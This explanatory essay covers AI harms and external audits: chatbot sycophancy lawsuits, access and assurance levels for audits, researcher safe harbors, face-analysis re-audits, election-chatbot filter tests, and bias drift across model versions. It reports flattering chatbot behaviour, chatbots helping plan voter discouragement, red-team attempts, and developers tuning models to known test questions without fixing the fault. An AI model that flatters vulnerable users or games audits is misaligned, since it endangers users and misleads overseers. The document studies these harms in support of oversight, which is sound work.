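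Warnings sometimes come from the person at risk. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs. A court can weigh one person's safety against another's privacy, but only after someone has noticed the danger and found a lawyer.

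For adults at risk of suicide, alerting a contact they chose in advance is probably the best compromise. OpenAI announced plans for such a feature in 2025. Users agree to the alert while they are well, which answers much of the privacy objection, although people with nobody to name may need the feature most.

### Missing safeguards or a product built to please

The plaintiffs disagree somewhat about what went wrong. A Californian man with bipolar disorder blames a lack of safeguards for ChatGPT allegedly deepening his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A mother whose suit is covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* blames the chatbot's design. The Raines blame both. They and several other families cite the same features: memory for intimate details, a human-like manner, flattery, a tendency to prolong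 conversations, and constant availability.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the safeguards were inadequate, OpenAI could add better classifiers and faster alerts without changing the rest of the product. If the design led vulnerable people to become dependent, those measures would reach some users in crisis, but the product would continue to lead others into crisis.

Some evidence suggests that the problem lay partly in the model. OpenAI's August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in only about half of the hard cases on emotional reliance, and retraining raised this to 97%. A missing filter would not explain these results. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 is further evidence of this problem in the model.

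The evidence that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to make users dependent is weaker. Memory and a friendly manner are useful to people who are not in crisis, so they do not prove that OpenAI meant to trap anyone. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but the company was describing an update that it released two weeks after Adam died and later rolled back. The lawyers also note that his use of ChatGPT soared after OpenAI relaxed its rules on suicide in February 2025, but a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway.

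OpenAI's explanation, that Adam was already at risk, is compatible with the other two. A flattering chatbot could do the most harm to users with a long history of suicidal thoughts, and these are also the users that safeguards most need to detect.

ChatGPT for Teens changed the design as well as the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, the testers found that it had largely dropped the follow-up questions chatbots use to keep people talking, but that other invitations to continue the conversation remained "pervasive even in crisis situations".

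## What an external audit is and what it needs in order to work

External auditors' findings depend largely on what the developer lets them see. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens from ordinary accounts, so it could only guess why parents had received no alerts. With access to OpenAI's rules for sending alerts, it would not have had to guess. How much to trust an audit also depends on who chose and paid the auditors.

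### Audit, evaluation, verification and red teaming

Suppose a bank says that its helpdesk chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee 99% of the time.

- An evaluation measures something. A tester asks the chatbot 1,000 questions about fees and gets 962 right answers.
- Verification checks a specific claim. A score of 96.2% is too far below 99% to be bad luck, so the bank's claim is false.
- Red teaming is a deliberate attack. A tester poses as a customer and tries to talk the chatbot into waiving a fee. One success proves that the weakness exists, but not how often customers would find it.
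- An audit can include all of these. The auditor also examines the bank's records, judges the results against a standard such as consumer law, and reports the conclusion to the people who need it.

The definitions of evaluation and verification follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes auditing the companies that build the most capable models. "Red team" comes from computer security, where it means a group authorised to attack an organisation as an enemy would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for outsiders who test released AI systems for a wider range of flaws, with or without the company's consent.

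### Who chose the auditor, and who paid

A company's own staff have the most access to its systems, but the company decides what happens to their findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

A paid contractor is outside the company, but the company may still control the work. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope of the audit, handled all publicity about the results, and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report.

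An auditor whom the company neither chose nor paid has the least reason to be lenient. The Center for Countering Digital Hate was one such auditor when it tested GPT-5 on prompts about suicide and eating disorders. But these auditors usually have only the access that any customer has, and some companies have threatened them with legal action.

The phrase "third-party audit" can describe work by either a contractor or an outsider, so it is a poor guide to the auditor's independence. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may work no differently from an internal review if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and need not act on the result.

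### The company, the model and the application

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit covers the company that develops the model, a model audit covers the trained model before its release, and an application audit covers a product built on it.

| Object of the audit | Documented harm | What an auditor might have found |
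|---|---|---|
| Governance | OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 | The company had no launch test for sycophancy and could release an update despite expert testers' doubts |
| Model | ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons | How often the model invents crimes when someone asks about a real person |
| Application | The Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares | The chatbot's answers contradicted the airline's own policy |

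Most harms, including GPT-4o's flattery, have causes at more than one level. Mökander and colleagues therefore want auditors at each level to use the others' results. For example, if a model audit finds that a model tends to invent facts, whoever audits an airline's chatbot built on that model should check its answers about fares. Their scheme leaves open who should carry out the audits and how to make companies act on the findings.

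Brundage and colleagues explain how an auditor who correctly assesses one part of a company can still misjudge the whole. The auditor may examine the best-known model while the company uses a riskier one internally. The company may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit. Parts that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The public product may be secure even though the model's weights are easy to steal. They propose auditing the whole company, but they cover only developers, so a deployer such as Air Canada would fall outside their scheme.

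### What each level of access can establish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot shifts its political answers to please the user.

An auditor with access only to the public product can open two accounts, pose as a conservative on one and a liberal on the other, and compare the answers. A clear difference shows that real users can get slanted answers. But the auditor can't tell whether the difference comes from the model, its hidden instructions or a filter, and the company may change the product during the test.

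Through the programming interface, the auditor can send thousands of prompts to a particular version of the model and estimate how often the answers shift. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence than finding some. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the fault could still occur once in 1,000 conversations. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean tests. Any such result applies only to conversations like the ones tested.

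In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) class both the public product and the basic programming interface as "black-box" access, because the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. They warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the fault.

With "white-box" access, the auditor can read the model's weights and internal calculations and can retrain a copy. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model flatters users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal calculations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample answers. Auditors may rarely get this result, because a capable model's calculations will probably contain information about what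 the user has said. Finding that information also would not prove that it affects the answers.

Other uses of white-box access are better established. Auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search automatically for prompts that defeat its safeguards. They can also test directly whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, by retraining a copy of the model on a few harmful examples and seeing whether the ability comes back.

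Casper and colleagues call access to a company's records and staff "outside-the-box" access. In the GPT-4o case, training records would have shown the new training signal based on users' ratings, and interviews could have revealed the testers' doubts. Auditors would still have needed to test the model to find out how often it flattered people.

An auditor's level of access also affects what a company can do about a fault. If the auditor sees only outputs, they can give the company a list of bad answers, and its main option is to train the model to avoid them. Casper and colleagues note that this can leave the underlying problem unfixed. An auditor who can trace the answers to part of the training data or the model gives the company a better chance of removing the cause.

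*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, works on any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since testing outputs works well for showing that a fault exists but poorly for explaining it or ruling it out.

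Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their tests remotely, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers, or work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites, is a precedent for on-site access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only the access an ordinary user has. A few, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, had been given more.

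### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; programming interface with filters on or off; some internal information | No evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company conceals; gaps between its written policies and what it does |
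| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | The company's safety tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; constant monitoring; the right to examine anything | The company has carried out no large training run in secret | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
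| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident records and hardware checks | The company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it wants to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion; chips that someone tampered with before delivery |

The levels describe confidence, not safety. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

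At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit, but consider it better than letting a company assess itself. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

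In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already possible and that AAL-2 could be by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed technology that did not yet exist, which they thought might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon. They very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Several of the writers work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from a larger market for audits. The writers are open about what each level misses, which is a strength of the proposal.

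### What the companies' own body proposes

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are leading AI developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for outside assessors:

- Confirmation: they check the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests or by reviewing its methods and reasoning.
- Robustness: they apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards.
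- Supplementation: they lend the developer expertise it lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

Only confirmation and robustness resemble an audit, because an expert who helps to design a company's tests is not checking them. The Forum even lets the developer's own staff do some robustness work if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests.

The two proposals differ most over who controls the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their methods, follow up whatever looks suspicious and examine the whole company. The Frontier Model Forum lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. It recommends giving assessors the "minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It describes its members' practices instead of setting a standard, and does not require developers to publish the findings or act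 on them.

The Forum acknowledges that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful abilities accessible. It also warns reviewers not to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

### How an audit is supposed to reduce harm

The case for audits depends on five conditions:

1. Auditors have enough access to find the fault.
2. They are independent, so they have no reason to overlook it.
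3. They have an agreed standard that tells them what counts as a fault.
4. They publish what they find.
5. Someone has a duty to act on it.

There is little direct evidence on how these conditions affect audits of language models, so Raji and colleagues looked at other industries. The evidence on access suggests that companies prepare for inspectors. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations when monitoring companies, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

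The evidence on independence is the strongest. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited firms did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were also more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly might help, but a new auditor has to learn how the company works, and studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results.

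Brundage and colleagues accept much of this evidence. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit and stop audit firms from depending heavily on one client. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope to be hired again, so Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on being rehired.

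An audit standard has to be precise enough for an auditor to determine whether a system meets it. Raji and colleagues contrast asking "Is there bias?" with asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular rule in US housing law. An auditor can answer the second question, and a regulator can enforce the rule. But a precise standard may encourage a company to meet the test and ignore everything else. There is still no detailed, generally accepted standard for auditing the most capable models.

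Publishing an audit's findings and requiring the company to act on them can partly replace each other. Embarrassing findings may push a company to fix a fault even if no law requires it to, and a regulator can order changes on the basis of a confidential report. Of the 13 audit systems that Raji and colleagues compared, 12 gave the auditor power to recommend or make changes, but only four required any public disclosure. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair to the public. This would protect trade secrets, but outsiders would have to trust the auditor about what the summary leaves out.

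The other conditions affect whether the report is correct, but a company can ignore even a correct report if it is unpublished and the company has no duty to act on it.

### The danger of audit washing

A weak audit may be worse than none, because a company that passes it can advertise the result, and customers and regulators may then stop looking for faults they would otherwise have found. Critics call this audit washing.

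Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, said its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", based on a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main complaint against the company, about how it had collected people's photographs. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues say this compromised the auditors' independence.

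Casper and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both recommend that every audit state its scope, access and methods, so that readers can discount a weak one. This will help specialists more than the public. Many people already believe that a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, which is more than auditors promise, and they could easily misread a label like "AAL-1" in the same way.

Others reply that weak audits are a necessary first step, since auditors need practice and companies need time to get used to being audited. But Casper and colleagues warn that if regulators come to accept tests of outputs alone, auditors may find it hard to obtain more access later.

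A better safeguard is to have someone inspect the auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, whose auditor also earned consulting fees from the company, the United States created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both want something similar for AI. AI auditors could also treat a company's unexplained refusal to provide information as a finding against it, as financial auditors are allowed to do.

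The objection is strong against audits whose scope the company sets and against broad claims based on narrow results, but much weaker against a limited audit that the auditor reports as limited. Without an audit, the public would have to rely on the company's own assessment, which can create false confidence just as easily.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Tests by uninvited outsiders may also break the company's rules. To check whether a chatbot will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask it for hate speech, which its terms of service probably forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing films and artwork. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also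 blocked credit cards and email addresses.

Researchers could also face lawsuits. In the United States, a company might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. Some researchers therefore choose safer subjects or share their results only with friends. Nobody knows how much research this has prevented, since the evidence comes from people who went ahead.

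Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who do research in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly, protecting users' privacy, and keeping dangerous details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance so that the company would not have to choose them itself.

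A safe harbor protects people based on how they behave, and they would have to justify their conduct afterwards. Someone who posed as a researcher and used a flaw to steal data would get no protection. A company also can't waive criminal law, so researchers who test whether an image generator will produce child abuse material would still need protection from the government.

The proposal had some effect before publication. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic research on model safety. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that Congress should encourage protection for AI safety research as it already did for security research.

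Companies can now adopt a standard text for protecting researchers, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) launched in January. HackerOne runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbor covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. It protects researchers only if the company has agreed to it. In disputes over good faith, HackerOne's guidance for security research refers both sides to the field's common practices, which is fairer than letting the company decide alone. OpenAI's public security page still invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", which leaves unclear whether a researcher who found racial bias would be covered.

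### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to get the report to someone who can fix it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Many researchers they spoke to did not know these systems existed. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US non-profit, had 53.

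Companies' reporting systems also accept different kinds of flaw. Google's reward programme for security flaws covers three of its four categories of prompt attack, and people must report harmful content elsewhere. These differences matter most when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the researcher has to fill in a separate form for each company. If they tell only one, the others may stay exposed.

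Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns a single form with six required fields into a report for several developers, agencies and databases. It doesn't store reports by default, and researchers choose who receives them. For child abuse material, the tool directs the person reporting it to the proper authorities, because even keeping the evidence may be a crime.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers also tried early versions of the tool with real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Each company that receives a report still decides whether to fix the flaw.

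## What audits have changed, and how long their findings last

The clearest evidence that an external audit can change a product comes from face analysis, which predates today's chatbots. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test to see whether the companies had fixed the fault.

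### Companies named in an audit and companies left out

The first audit used photographs of members of parliaments, with enough women and darker-skinned people to measure the errors for each group separately. In December 2017 the auditors sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and the companies' names became public about seven weeks later. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ each took about six months.

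On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions. They also tested programs from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face recognition company. The first audit had covered neither company. The "gap" below is a program's error rate on the group it classified worst minus its error rate on the group it classified best, in percentage points. The group classified worst was always darker-skinned women.

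| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

The three audited companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, because the programs had rarely misclassified them before.

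An independent re-test was useful because IBM's own version of the test gave a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.46%, than the 16.97% Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the answers to which its program assigned more than 99% confidence.

The table looks like an experiment with a control group, but half of the control data is missing. To isolate the effect of the audit, one would need

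(change at audited companies) − (change at other companies).

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so how fast they were improving is unknown. They may have been improving just as fast as the other three companies, from a worse starting point. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose Amazon and Kairos at random. They picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because it was selling face recognition to the police.

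Even so, the audit probably made a difference. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and the largest gains were for the group it had singled out. Naming several competitors at once may also have helped, because each company could see that its rivals might fix the problem first.

### Improvement on the audited task

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, looked for the same kind of bias in tasks that earlier audits had not covered. In October 2019 they tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then, public audits had covered gender classification at Microsoft and Amazon, but not at Clarifai. The figures below are again percentage-point gaps between the groups with the best and worst results.

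| Company | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on the task that auditors had publicised, but a very large one on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks they expect to be tested on. The results fit that explanation, but three companies are too few to establish a rule, and Clarifai, which no one had audited, had the smallest gap on age.

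If the underlying problem was a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training photographs, the companies probably did much to correct it. Microsoft and IBM both implied that better data was behind their updates, and better data addresses the cause much more directly than a filter does. But if the problem was that the companies sold face analysis without testing it on different groups, the results for age suggest that they kept doing so.

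Some critics object to the product itself. A program that sorts everyone into male or female will misclassify non-binary people no matter how accurate it becomes, and accurate face recognition can make police surveillance more effective. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. These decisions came during mass protests over racism in the United States, so the audits were at most one of several causes.

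### Chatbots and election questions

The best-documented case involving chatbots began in 2023, when AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, asked Microsoft's Copilot simple questions about elections. The group found factual errors in 30% of the answers. In spring 2024 it worked with the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* to test whether chatbots would help plan a dishonest political campaign, including by suggesting ways to discourage people from voting. The chatbots helped, and Microsoft promised new safeguards. The European Commission was also asking Microsoft and Google how they were managing the risks that generative AI posed to elections.

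Both companies added filters that stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. Copilot users instead saw a message that the chatbot could not respond to the topic, with a suggestion to look at Bing's search results.

In July 2024 AI Forensics tested how reliably the filters worked, using a method described in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin et al., 2025). The team wrote 50 questions about that year's European Parliament election and 50 about the US presidential election, translated them into nine other languages, and put every version to Copilot twice, for 2,000 queries in total. They also ran a much smaller test of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT by hand in five languages.

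AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024) found that Gemini's filter blocked 98% of the election questions and Copilot's about half. ChatGPT's website had no additional filter for elections. One of ChatGPT's mistakes was to claim that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, although Belgium and several others do.

Copilot's block rate varied widely between languages. It blocked 90% of questions about the European election in English, 80% in Polish, 74% in Italian and 72% in French, but only 28% in German and less than 30% in Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish. The rate also differed between elections. When Stanusch and colleagues asked 20 nearly identical questions in Dutch about each election, Copilot blocked 45% of those about the American election and 25% of those about the European one, in which Dutch people could vote.

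Google had also put its filter only on the public website. A business that paid to use Gemini through the API received answers that the website would have blocked.

Three months later the team asked Copilot 50 of the questions again in four languages. Protection had weakened in English, where the blocking rate fell from 90% to 30%, and in Polish, where it fell from 80% to 28%. This brought both down to about the level of Dutch and Romanian, which had stayed at around 30%. Microsoft had not explained the change, which the researchers say they found by chance.

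### What happened when auditors reported the errors

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, used three German state elections to find out whether companies would act on its reports. Thuringia and Saxony voted on 1 September 2024 and Brandenburg on 22 September. The group reported its findings on the first two elections to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, then checked whether their models' answers about the third had changed. It wrote 817 prompts and collected 598,717 responses between late July and the end of September.

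Microsoft's Copilot was the only product that visibly changed. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the share of questions Copilot blocked rose from about 35% in August to about 80%. Microsoft was also the only company to give AlgorithmWatch data on how people used its chatbot. The timing makes it likely that the reports helped, but Microsoft had told the group that it was already monitoring the elections to improve its systems, so it might have tightened the filter anyway.

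The filter blocked about 80% of questions about how the elections worked, but its block rate was only 2% for some prompts about parties or candidates. AlgorithmWatch found that models sometimes invented scandals, which can damage a candidate, and it recommended safeguards that cover candidates by name.

How auditors access a system can affect the dispute over their findings. AlgorithmWatch tested Gemini and ChatGPT through their programming interfaces because it could not automate tests of their websites. According to *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024), Google objected that most people use Gemini through its app or website, where Google's own tests showed the filter working. AlgorithmWatch accepted that the website blocked election questions very effectively. OpenAI did not reply.

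Through the programming interface, Gemini answered inaccurately 45% of the time before the September 1 elections and 60% of the time before the Brandenburg election. GPT-3.5's rate stayed at about 30% and GPT-4o's at about 14%. Questions about different states and candidates may differ in difficulty, so Gemini's higher rate does not necessarily mean that the model became worse. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the reports led Google or OpenAI to make their models more accurate.

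There could also be more than one reason for the difference between the results in German and the later fall in Copilot's other languages. Microsoft may have strengthened the filter for the German elections while relaxing it elsewhere, or it may have relaxed it everywhere once those elections were over. The two studies do not show which happened, because AI Forensics did not include German in its later test.

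### A refusal does not make a model more accurate

Microsoft and Google both put filters in place. Gemini's filter worked well on its website, but Copilot's worked well only in some languages and for a limited time.

It is harder to say whether fewer people received false information. If Copilot would answer 30 of every 100 election questions wrongly without a filter, and the filter blocks right and wrong answers equally often, the results per 100 questions would be as follows.

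| Filter | Blocked | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| English, July 2024 | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| German, July 2024 | 28 | about 22 | about 50 |
| English, three months later | 30 | 21 | 49 |

On these assumptions, the English filter at its strictest blocked nine in ten wrong answers and nine in ten correct ones. Losing a correct answer does little harm if the user goes on to find an official source, but more if the user gives up. The number of people affected was probably modest in the German case, where Microsoft's data showed a few thousand related queries in the four days around each election. It is unclear how many of those users were still deciding how to vote.

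The filter did not fix the cause of the errors, because it gave the model no new information about elections and did not make it better at distinguishing two politicians with the same name. Gemini shows this most clearly. Its website refused nearly every question, but Google's models often answered wrongly when reached by another route. Copilot seemed more accurate by September 2024, when about 5% to 10% of the answers it gave had clear errors. But the filter was blocking many questions by then, and the rest may have been easier, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 30% found in 2023.

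A filter on one product also does not cover the next product a company launches. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search shortly before the 2024 US election. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* (2024) found that ChatGPT Search moderated election questions less consistently than Copilot and Gemini, and that it linked to Russian state media banned in the EU. Bing and Google had safeguards against such links.

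Companies have since replaced the models in these tests, so the error rates can't be used to judge today's chatbots. The fall in Copilot's blocking rate is still relevant, because any company that runs its own filter can loosen it without telling anyone. An auditor who had tested Copilot only in July 2024 would have published a blocking rate for English that was far too high by the autumn.

### Repeating an audit over 13 months

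*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how quickly an audit of a language model goes out of date. The study gave models a pitch for a new business and a short profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. Some founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and others the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins, such as French, Latinx or Kurdish.

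The audit tested each model 25 times on each of 216 combinations, making 5,400 calls per model per run. Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, exactly a year later, and again five weeks after that, for a total of 248,400 calls.

The main measure was the "elite premium", or how much more money the models gave to founders from the famous universities. To compare models that invest very different sums, the study divides the premium by the spread of the amounts:

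*d* = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) ÷ standard deviation.

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average. The amounts had a standard deviation of about €36,000, so the effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In September 2026, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name. Facchini sent it the same prompts as in 2025 and found that the elite premium had fallen to €12,966 (*d* = 0.37). The model's 2025 preference for founders with French names over those with White American names (*d* = 0.30) had disappeared. When Facchini repeated the run five weeks later, the elite premium was almost unchanged (*d* = 0.38), which suggests that the fall over the year was more than the usual variation between runs.

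Taken together, the nine effects in the audit changed more than chance would explain. The evidence for any single change is weaker, and none passed the study's strictest test, which accounts for the small number of names and for testing nine effects at once. Facchini cannot tell why the results changed. OpenAI might have altered the software or settings around the model, or replaced the model and kept its name.

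**Models and their successors.** The second study compared the four models from 2025 with the ones their developers offered as successors.

| Original and successor | Elite premium, original | Elite premium, successor | What happened to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 | OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
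| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | The hosting service removed it on 14 May 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |

Every successor still favoured elite founders, but the overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. The OpenAI pair gives the fairest comparison because Facchini tested both models on the same day. In the other three pairs, the tests were a year apart, so some of the difference may have causes other than the change of model. The elite premium itself changed enough to pass the strictest statistical test only in the DeepSeek pair.

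DeepSeek's models also show how an audit can miss a bias by measuring only one outcome. Between the old model and the new one, the elite premium among founders who received money fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the chance of receiving any money rose from 7 percentage points to 33. The new model funded elite founders far more often than the old one had, and other founders about as often as before. An auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

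The third study checked whether the result depended on the original pitch, which was for an AI language-learning tool. Six models judged that pitch and five others, in fields such as healthcare, finance and logistics. The elite premium was clearly present in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The premium is useful here because it is a large, measurable preference that every model shared. The study does not claim that it is unfair, because an investor might have a reason to value an elite degree. The limits of the research include using only one type of task and not checking how readers perceive the names. Facchini also developed the theory behind the first two studies after collecting their data, so they fit the theory but do not test it independently.

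### How a bias can outlast the evidence for it

Facchini argues that a bias can persist after the evidence for it is out of date. Models from different developers learn from similar text, much of which treats an elite education as a mark of talent, so a preference for elite founders can appear in model after model. An audit, by contrast, measures what one named model returned on a particular date. When the developer replaces that model, its successor may have the same bias, but the audit's figure describes a product that nobody uses any more.

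Suppose an investment firm had audited Gemini 3.7 Flash in September 2026. From 8 October, Google sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. The firm's software would have kept working under the old name, and the answers would not have revealed the switch. In the study's tests, the elite premium was *d* = 0.41 for the older model and 0.61 for the newer one. The firm would still be right to expect a bias, but it would underestimate its size even though it had changed nothing itself.

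Google announced the switch in its changelog, so an attentive customer could have found out. Facchini examined the public policies and contracts of five developers and a hosting service, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. The companies said they would give between zero and six months' notice before retiring a standard model. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months, but gave only three for the models in the study. New York City, by comparison, lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

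An old audit that found a bias is still useful if the bias persists. Someone who read in 2025 that language models favour elite founders would have been well prepared for 2026. A finding that a model treats two groups equally is much less useful later, because models can gain preferences as well as lose them, so a business has little reason to assume that the successor will also treat the groups equally. GPT-4.1's treatment of French names changed within a year, although the model was still called GPT-4.1.

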